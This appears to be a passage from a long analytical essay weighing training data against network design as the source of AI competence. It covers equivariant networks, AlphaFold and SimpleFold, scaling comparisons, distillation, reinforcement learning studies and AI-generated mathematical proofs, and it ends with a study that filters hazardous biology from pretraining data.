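The figure for rotation is probably too low, because it counts only the directions in which one distant atom can lie. Counting the rotations of everything else around that direction would multiply it by about 250. However, networks interpolate between orientations, and a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms facing many ways. No dataset could cover all the ways to renumber the atoms. Nearly all modern networks for atoms therefore build in the symmetries for renumbering and shifts, including most of those called "unconstrained". The dispute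 is mainly about whether to build in rotation, reflection and the conservation of energy.

### Protein folding with fewer and fewer special parts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain. Jumper and colleagues built a lot of biology and geometry into its design. The program first looks up related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences, because positions that evolve together are often close together in the folded protein. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, then keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Its *triangle updates* revise the entry for $i$ and $j$ using the entries that link each to a third amino acid $k$. These updates are useful because distances in a real object must satisfy $d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$, and separate guesses about pairs may not fit together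 into any shape. Finally, an equivariant module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation.

In CASP14, a blind contest held in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Competitors could train on the same public archive of structures, the Protein Data Bank, so the data alone can't explain the gap. DeepMind had more computing power than most teams, but the training run took only about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Jumper and colleagues credit the geometry built into the network with letting it learn far more efficiently from limited data. Data still mattered a great deal. Accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and removing two of the sequence collections lowered the score by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

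Three years later, DeepMind took out several of these parts. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues describe in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, for which rigid pieces designed for amino acids are poorly suited. The developers replaced the equivariant module with a diffusion model that works on raw atom positions and has no built-in rotational symmetry. They had already noticed that simplifying the old module reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only slightly. They also shrank the part that handles related sequences. But they largely kept the 48 blocks that process the pair table, and the review *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition* lists triangle updates among the operations in these blocks.

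AlphaFold 3 predicts proteins more accurately than the version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, so the deleted parts weren't essential. But the new design has its own errors. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and on a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong 4.4% of the time. It also tended to predict compact structure in regions that are actually floppy. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this second error by adding the older system's predictions to the training data, which restored some of the old design's competence through data.

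Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, dropping the pair table, the triangle updates and the search for related sequences. It uses ordinary transformer blocks with an objective closely related to diffusion. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall predicted shape matches the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder of the two test sets.

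| System | Looks up related sequences | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Yes | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| ESMFold | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold model reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier set and 85% on the harder one. Like SimpleFold, ESMFold gets its evolutionary information from a language model trained on protein sequences, but it keeps a pair table. The two perform about equally well. Much of SimpleFold's remaining gap to AlphaFold 2 may therefore come from not looking up related sequences, and less of it from the missing triangle updates. This is only a guess, because the training data also differ.

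The training data are also the main reason for caution about SimpleFold. Its largest model trained on about 160,000 experimental structures, about 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold, and 8.6 million from a collection of AlphaFold and ESMFold predictions. Specialised systems therefore produced about 98% of its training structures. AlphaFold 2 also trained on about 356,000 predicted structures, but these came from an earlier copy of the same network that had learned from experimental structures.

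SimpleFold shows that a general network can learn what specialised networks have already learned. It is unclear whether it could have learned this from 160,000 experimental structures alone. In a test of a version with 700 million weights, accuracy tended to rise as Wang and colleagues added predicted structures to the experimental ones. Betker could count SimpleFold as a success for data, although most of its training data exist because somebody designed AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold also has some chemistry built in. It restricts some attention to nearby parts of the chain, takes reference shapes for amino acids from a rule-based program, and has an extra training objective for distances between neighbouring atoms.

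### Symmetric and plain networks as compute grows

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which rigid objects fall and collide, and trained networks to predict where the objects would go next. One network was a standard transformer and the other an equivariant transformer with a similar layout. With budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs and practically unlimited data, the lowest loss at compute $C$ followed

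$$L_{\text{plain}} = 1.03\,C^{-0.268}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = 0.14\,C^{-0.236}.$$

At $10^{18}$ FLOPs the equivariant network's loss is about half the plain network's, and the plain network would need around 12 times as much compute to match it. The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so there is no clear sign that the advantage grows or shrinks. However, FLOP counts overstate the equivariant network's advantage, because its many small operations used the processors inefficiently. Runs with equal FLOP counts could differ tenfold in duration.

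With few scenes to learn from, the plain transformer fell much further behind, but augmentation closed that gap when training repeated the data thousands of times. This is a little surprising, because people usually recommend built-in symmetry for small datasets. If a program can easily make transformed copies, the better argument for symmetry is that it saves compute. The transformer was also only relatively plain, since Brehmer and colleagues had both networks move each object as a rigid whole, which improved the predictions substantially in early trials.

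In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an advantage that does grow, in this case for modelling forces between atoms. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, and each model fitted on a single graphics processor. The loss fell roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute, so halving the loss takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much compute.

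| Network | What it tracks | $\gamma$ | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed rotating objects | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Neither augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the plain network's exponent. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't rely on a network to learn symmetry by itself, especially at large scale.

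I don't think the table supports so strong a claim. EGNN respects rotational symmetry exactly, yet its exponent is much closer to the plain network's than to eSEN's. eSEN's exponent also improved when it tracked more detailed objects, although every version was symmetric. A rich description of geometry seems to account for much of the advantage, and symmetry alone for less. The plain network was also a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on this task and used a simpler network, which got worse when they made it deeper.

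Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) did get a transformer to work. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, they trained one with a billion weights on raw atom coordinates, first to predict energies and forces sorted into bins, and then to predict their exact values. With the same data and training compute, its accuracy was competitive with that of a physics-based network, at least on some measures. Its attention also faded with distance, dropping off at around 6 to 12 Å, about where designers of specialised networks usually set a cutoff by hand. The transformer may therefore have learned from data how interactions weaken with distance, although attention between two atoms is not a measure of the force between them.

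Bigi and colleagues also disagree with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. They report that, on large materials datasets, networks without built-in rotational symmetry can be more accurate and faster than networks that have it. The networks without it often need more passes through the data, as *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) also notes. Part of their speed comes from predicting forces directly, which is two to three times faster than deriving them from the energy but does not guarantee that simulations conserve energy.

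The unconstrained networks learn only approximate symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested many published models for rotational symmetry. Designs with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, mostly 1.000, while three unconstrained families scored near zero. Among models that didn't enforce mirror symmetry, some had learned it to the limit of the computer's precision and others clearly hadn't, and the size of the training set didn't predict which.

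A model with a low score on such a test can still be useful. According to Bigi and colleagues, small violations rarely affect the quantities chemists want, and users can correct most of them by rotating the structure randomly at each step of a simulation or by averaging predictions over several orientations. Calculations of a crystal's vibrations need more care. The same laboratory still uses built-in symmetry in a new design, presented in *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning* (Bigi, Domina and colleagues, 2026).

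These studies disagree more about whether symmetry's advantage grows than about whether symmetry helps. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured the gap using small models and a poor plain baseline, so I would not extrapolate it far. But the good results for plain networks required very large datasets, which many branches of chemistry don't have.

### Large pretrained models against small tuned ones

Another way to cope with scarce labels is to pretrain a large network on unlabelled data from the same field. Such *foundation models* became dominant in language processing after BERT in 2018. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) checked whether the same had happened in genomics, satellite imagery and time-series forecasting. Across more than 50 tasks, they compared over 30 foundation models with small models trained only on each task's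 data.

For genomes and satellite pictures, an automated program started from a standard convolutional network. It chose how wide an area each layer should read and how far apart the points it reads should be, then tuned the training settings. For forecasting, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

$$\hat{x}_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x_{t-k}.$$

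Standard software typically tries $p$ up to about five. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, which turned out to be critical.

| Field and measure | Small tuned model | Best foundation model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics, average score (higher is better) | 0.761, no pretraining | 0.725, pretrained on 35 billion DNA letters |
| Satellite images, average score (higher is better) | 77.85, no pretraining | 78.80, pretrained on 8 million images |
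| Forecasting, average error (lower is better) | 0.551, with 513 weights | 0.538, with 5 million weights |

The small models won only in genomics, largely because of their results on one group of tasks, which concerned chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. In the other two fields, they came close to the best foundation model and beat most of the rest. When each task had only a fifth of its usual training data, which is when pretraining should help most, at most two foundation models beat the small models in any field.

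This is evidence about transfer more than about the merits of specialised design. The foundation models had seen far more data from the right field and gained little from it. The convolutional search was itself fairly general, since it adapted networks to both genomes and satellite images without an expert in either. But it did worse than the leading models at forecasting, where people had to choose another method by hand.

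The foundation models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how the newest ones would perform. It also leaves out uses such as exploratory research on genomes. The criticism of weak baselines should remain valid for longer. Many of the papers that introduced these models compared them only with other foundation models, though a forecaster with 513 weights would have been easy to add.

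### How many pictures a transformer needs

In computer vision, a general design has a longer record of catching up with specialised ones. The vision transformer lacks most of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images. When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2020, it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. It roughly matched them with 14 million images and outperformed them after pretraining on about 300 million.

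Better training soon removed most of that need for data. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a transformer of the same size on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from about 78% to 83.1%. They relied heavily on augmentation, such as cropping, recolouring and blending pictures. With a convolutional network as a teacher, their best version reached 85.2%. Both methods still depend on knowledge about pictures. Whoever chooses the augmentations has to know that a recoloured cat is still a cat, and the teacher passes on some of what its convolutions helped it learn, much as AlphaFold's predictions passed on knowledge to SimpleFold.

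Convolutional networks improved as well. Xu and colleagues recount how ConvNeXt, from 2022, came from a methodical attempt to make them more like transformers without adding attention. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images and matched vision transformers that had used similar compute, so the networks' built-in assumptions had not become a handicap at the largest scale tested. The crossover at 300 million images therefore partly reflected the training recipes of 2020.

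### When built-in knowledge pays

A simplified calculation shows why it matters how exact the knowledge is. Suppose that after $n$ examples a general method has an error of $V_g/n$, and a specialised one has an error of $V_s/n + B$. $V_s$ is smaller than $V_g$ because the specialised method has fewer possibilities to rule out. $B$ is the error that never goes away because the built-in rule is partly wrong. The specialised method is better as long as

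$$n < \frac{V_g - V_s}{B}.$$

If $V_g$ is 1,000, $V_s$ is 100 and $B$ is 0.01, the general method overtakes the specialised one after 90,000 examples. If the specialised method's rule is exact, $B$ is zero and the general method never overtakes it. Real errors fall along other curves, but an exact rule still has an advantage because it won't turn out to be wrong as more data arrive.

Building an exact rule into a network can still take too much compute to be the better choice, because equivariant operations are often slow on current hardware. The case for building in a rule is clear for renumbering the atoms, which takes little compute to build in and is infeasible to learn from renumbered copies. Mirror symmetry is much easier to learn from data, since a single reflected copy of each example supplies the missing information. Rotation falls between these cases, which is probably why competent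 groups still disagree about whether to build it in.

Approximate knowledge is more likely to help when data are scarce and nobody can generate more. AlphaFold 2's treatment of amino acids as rigid pieces was useful then, but it became an obstacle once the system also had to handle drugs and DNA. This partly fits Sutton's warning that hand-built knowledge helps at first and later hinders progress. But DeepMind took only a few years to remove those parts, and by then AlphaFold 2 had already produced predictions that simpler networks now learn from.

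## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic change the training data, the network and the amount of compute together between releases, and they publish little about any of them. Comparing their models therefore can't separate the effects of these changes the way Patel and Han did by crossing recipes and corpora. Commercial systems are still useful evidence, partly because their makers train them with far more compute than anyone uses in a controlled experiment. A single success refutes a claim that such models can't do something. A pattern across many systems is weaker evidence, because several explanations usually fit it.

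### Why models are good at some tasks and bad at others

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months as a researcher there, to sell training data to AI companies. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that models are extraordinarily good at some things and bad at closely related ones. He thinks they have improved fastest where results are easy to check, as with mathematical proofs and code. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Ho also argues that most economically important skills hardly appear in existing datasets. One of his examples is complex data analysis in bioinformatics, where even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time.

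Ho's company sells the remedy he recommends. Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, makes a similar argument. He thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised, improving at programming and advanced mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or decline. He also thinks early language models seemed general only because their training text covered so many subjects. Hunt is about 40% confident in all this.

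Both men combine two explanations, a shortage of examples and a shortage of automatic checks. The case of good prose helps to separate them, because training sets contain an enormous amount of it but no program can grade it reliably. If Hunt is right that the models' writing has stopped improving, then plentiful examples aren't enough, and training lacks a way to score the output. Scoring is part of the objective, and so of the training procedure. The models' uneven progress is therefore only partly evidence for the importance of data. Some of the unevenness may also come from measurement, since progress is easiest to see where answers are easy to mark.

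The Decoder summarises a different explanation from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. He thinks language models are good at deduction and induction but can't invent a cause that nobody has yet described, and he proposes adding models of the world in which a system can run experiments. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix such a fault. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports a study in *Nature* that predicts results on unfamiliar tasks from a profile of each model's abilities. The study traces contradictory claims about whether AI can reason to tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities. A model may therefore fail one of two similar-looking tasks because that task is harder, not because the training data lacked examples of it. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* adds that employers designed jobs around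 human abilities, so a model that can't fill a whole job doesn't necessarily lack general ability.

The best support for Ho is how much AI companies spend on particular skills. Dwarkesh (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that companies have paid doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and sample answers aimed at specific abilities. In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh describes job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. If competence carried over easily from one kind of office work to another, companies could presumably save much of that money.

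Dwarkesh also compares models with people. By adulthood a person has heard and read about 200 million words, he estimates, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Bigger models need less data, but not nearly enough to close that gap. The Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted the loss of a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}},$$

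where $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When developers divide compute between $N$ and $D$ as well as possible, the term for size is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large. That saves a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, while the gap between people and models can be close to a million.

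People also learn from sight and touch, which the word count leaves out. Dwarkesh replies that blind and deaf people, who get much less of this information, have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Although he calls data the main driver of AI progress, his essay is evidence against the view that design hardly matters if he is right, because the human brain has a different design and gets far more competence out of each word.

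### How quickly rivals catch up

Dwarkesh's main evidence that data drive progress is the speed at which weaker companies catch up with stronger ones. A rival can collect a model's answers through its API, the interface that lets other programs use it, and train its own model on them. It can't obtain settings, training tricks or small improvements to the architecture that way. He argues that catching up would be harder if those produced most of the progress.

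Training on another model's answers is called *distillation*. The objective can be ordinary next-token prediction, with the other model's text in place of human text. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same network, a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights. After long reinforcement learning, the network solved 47.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition called AIME. After training on text generated with R1, it solved 72.6%. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained on the same text, solved 70.0%. The two distilled networks were developed separately but scored almost the same, which supports Betker's view, though both are transformers and this is only one test.

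Dwarkesh's premise about the speed of catching up is roughly correct, though measurements vary. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tracks *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he uses one fixed version of a benchmark index and finds when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, because on this measure it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Most of the major open models he tracks were two to six months behind at release.

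Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, which is based on how long a task models can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag depends on the tests used, at roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on private ones. The history of the gap is also uncertain. That analysis puts the smallest gap around January 2025, while yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts the largest gap, nearly ten months, at December 2024.

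We would expect followers to lag more on private tests than on public ones if they copy answers to familiar kinds of question, but also if they tuned their models to public benchmarks without copying anyone. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the White House stepped up accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies within a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026. These accusations don't establish how much of any model's ability came from distillation.

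Rivals can also catch up in other ways, none of which requires data to be the main cause of progress. Some methods are public, such as DeepSeek's recipe for R1, which other laboratories reproduced within months. Staff take know-how with them when they change employers, as in Ho's own departure from OpenAI. Compute can make up for a late start too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure in July 2024, was trained with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, one of the largest training runs disclosed at the time.

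Another problem with Dwarkesh's argument from quick copying is that it explains how competence spreads better than where it comes from. Suppose a leading company invents a better training method and its model gives better answers as a result. A rival that trains on those answers gains much of the benefit without knowing the method. The rival improves through distillation, but the answers it copies are better because of the new method.

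### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

After pretraining, companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more probable. Gains from the same procedure have varied widely between pretrained models.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models of three billion weights on a number game. For example, a player might make 54 from 3, 7 and 25 with $(25-7)\times 3$. After identical training, Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing attempts, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers showed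 it worked examples containing these habits. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well if they contained the habits, and so did further pretraining on mathematical web text selected for the same habits.

This controlled change to the data supports Betker's view. The difference between the two models came mostly from their training data, since training on different data removed it.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

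| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The false rewards generally did not help Llama and OLMo models. Before this training, Qwen wrote short pieces of code while reasoning in about 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run them. Those answers were more often correct than its others. Training raised the share of answers containing code above 90%, even with random rewards.

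A random reward can have this effect because a safety limit in the algorithm stops each update from raising a token's probability by more than about a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 in one update, but a token at 0.85 is never restricted, because its limit would be 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Over many updates, the model increasingly produces the outputs it already produced most often. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gain from random rewards disappeared.

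Part of Qwen's gain may come from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest of the question word for word more than half the time, which Llama could rarely do. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, Qwen improved steadily only when trained with correct rewards.

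Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the general question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their pretrained versions when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. The pattern held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In an exaggerated example, a pretrained model that solves every problem in a set 2% of the time would solve 99.4% of them within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might turn it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues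 concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly made existing solutions more frequent, while distillation added new ones.

A simple version of the mathematics points the same way. Many training runs penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the initial probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

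$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward of 1 for a correct solution, a success rate of 1% becomes 99.6%, but a rate of zero stays at zero. In practice a very low rate is nearly as bad, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts and makes a thousand has only about a 0.1% chance of getting a reward to learn from. This is why Dwarkesh thinks reinforcement learning still needs human examples in every field, to make success likely enough at the start.

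However, counting any success in 256 attempts is a lenient test. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead on AIME.

The formula also treats every output separately, whereas a network uses the same weights across problems. Success on easy problems can make success on harder ones more likely, and further training can build on that. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented string operations with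 meaningless names, then rewarded it for combining two of them. The model also learned to combine longer chains. Ordinary training on correct examples of the same problems did not have this effect.

The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning runs mostly bring out what pretraining supplied, and that the choice of pretrained model can then matter more than the reward. Longer runs on suitable problems can build new skills out of old ones. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning. Most of the academic experiments used much less compute, so they may understate what reinforcement learning adds in commercial models.

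### Learning without human examples

In board games, reinforcement learning doesn't need a pretrained model. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, received only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It began by playing random moves against itself. A network estimated the value of each position and suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead to improve on those suggestions. The network then learned to predict the improved moves and the game's result. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

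DeepMind used an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, to compare learning from human games with learning from self-play. It trained two networks with the same architecture, one on games that people, mostly strong amateurs, had played online, and the other through self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second became the stronger player within a day. Training on human games had taught the first network to play but had also limited how well it played.

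In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that companies have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve their strongest models. They expect future systems to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or a person's heart rate instead of human opinions. In mathematics, they cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

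A system can gain experience quickly when a computer can simulate the task perfectly, as with chess. Gaining experience on the road takes much longer. Transformer notes that Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still makes odd mistakes. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Algorithms such as DreamerV3 reduce the need for real experience by training on imagined sequences, but they first have to learn an accurate enough model of the world.

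Self-generated experience also changes what it means to say that competence comes from data. Betker was writing about a dataset that exists before training. In self-play, the model $\pi_t$ acts in an environment $E$, and its behaviour produces the next batch of data:

$$D_t \sim (\pi_t, E), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \text{update}(\pi_t, D_t).$$

Each batch of games depends on the rules, the current network and the compute available. If these games count as data, AlphaZero's competence came from data, but so did nearly everything that any learning program can do. If "data" means records that people collected beforehand, AlphaZero had none. Dwarkesh uses the broader definition and calls reinforcement learning a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers spend compute to find good examples. Kourabi and Patel describe much the same spending as compute, though they don't disagree with him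 about what the companies are doing.

On the broad view, it is hard to give two architectures the same data, because each will generate its own. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did so with pairs of identical networks trained on Atari games. One network chose the moves, and the other learned from the same stream of experience without ever controlling the game. On many games, the passive network did far worse when it was later tested as the player. The active network could act on its mistaken estimates and get results that contradicted them, so its data corrected its own errors but not the passive network's.

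### Proofs that nobody had written

Sceptics sometimes describe language models as elaborate search engines that return what people have already written. An episode at OpenAI in October 2025 seemed to confirm this. Staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the maintainer of the problem list had missed.

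A year later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It holds that waves may focus extremely sharply, but only briefly, so the focusing should be much weaker at a typical moment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof settles local smoothing, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. It depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The models produced the proof on 18 October 2026, and by the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

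Retrieval can't account for this, because there was no known proof to retrieve. An unpublished draft might have contained one, and outsiders can't search the training data to check. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic raised this possibility about an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that the company denied it. But unpublished drafts would be a strange explanation for hundreds of results. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that by early October OpenAI had released solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, or about one in eleven, mostly using a single standard prompt.

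The models did more than imitate the literature, since one of their results contradicted what experts believed. In the same announcement as the local smoothing result, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it was widely believed, and hundreds of papers relied on it.

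The proofs still rely heavily on human work. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a partial result on how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that OpenAI's proof of the full result starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with tools that number theorists had known for decades, but in a part of geometry where few people would have tried them. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom attributes that success to superhuman patience combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. The model could have learned those techniques from its training data, but trying them so patiently takes compute.

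These results refute a narrow version of the case for data, in which a model can only return or lightly rearrange its examples. Betker could still say that any large model trained on the same mathematics would have found the same proofs, and nobody has run that comparison. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes a related complaint about the unit distance result, that without testing older models on the same problem, one can't tell whether the model was more capable or the search was longer. A mathematician did get the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Yuen provides a small comparison in the other direction. He had set GPT 5.5 to work on his own problem a month before OpenAI's proof, and it made little progress.

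Mathematics is also unusually favourable to models that go beyond their training data. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a program could in principle find the proof without any examples, by generating every possible text and checking each one. This search is too large to carry out in practice, because 50 symbols can form about $10^{1699}$ texts of 1,000 symbols. Training on human proofs helps a model pick out promising steps, and a proof checker rejects its mistakes. Reasoning alone can't supply facts about the world in this way. For example, it can't show whether a new drug damages the liver if the answer depends on measurements that nobody has made.

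## Safety experiments that change behaviour by changing training data

If reasoning alone can't supply facts about the world, a model trained without certain facts should lack them. AI safety researchers have a practical reason to test this, since some facts are dangerous and a model's conduct may depend on its training text. They have trained sets of models that differ only in their data. This directly tests the causal claim in Betker's post, which predicts that adding or removing data should add or remove a competence. Most of these experiments use a single architecture, so they can't show how much the network matters.

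### Taking hazardous biology out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained transformers with 6.9 billion weights on web text from which they had removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from specialist papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small classifier then reads the rest and keeps those it rates as harmless. Some versions of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, with better material in a final phase of 50 billion. Even using both filter stages for all the training data added less than 1% to the compute.

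Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on the standard test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

| Filter, main stage | Filter, final stage | Hazardous knowledge, with options | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
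|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models do little better than guessing when the answer options are hidden. If the options are visible, the models keep about half of the original advantage over guessing, perhaps because some questions still contain clues. Filtering hardly changes the models' general knowledge.

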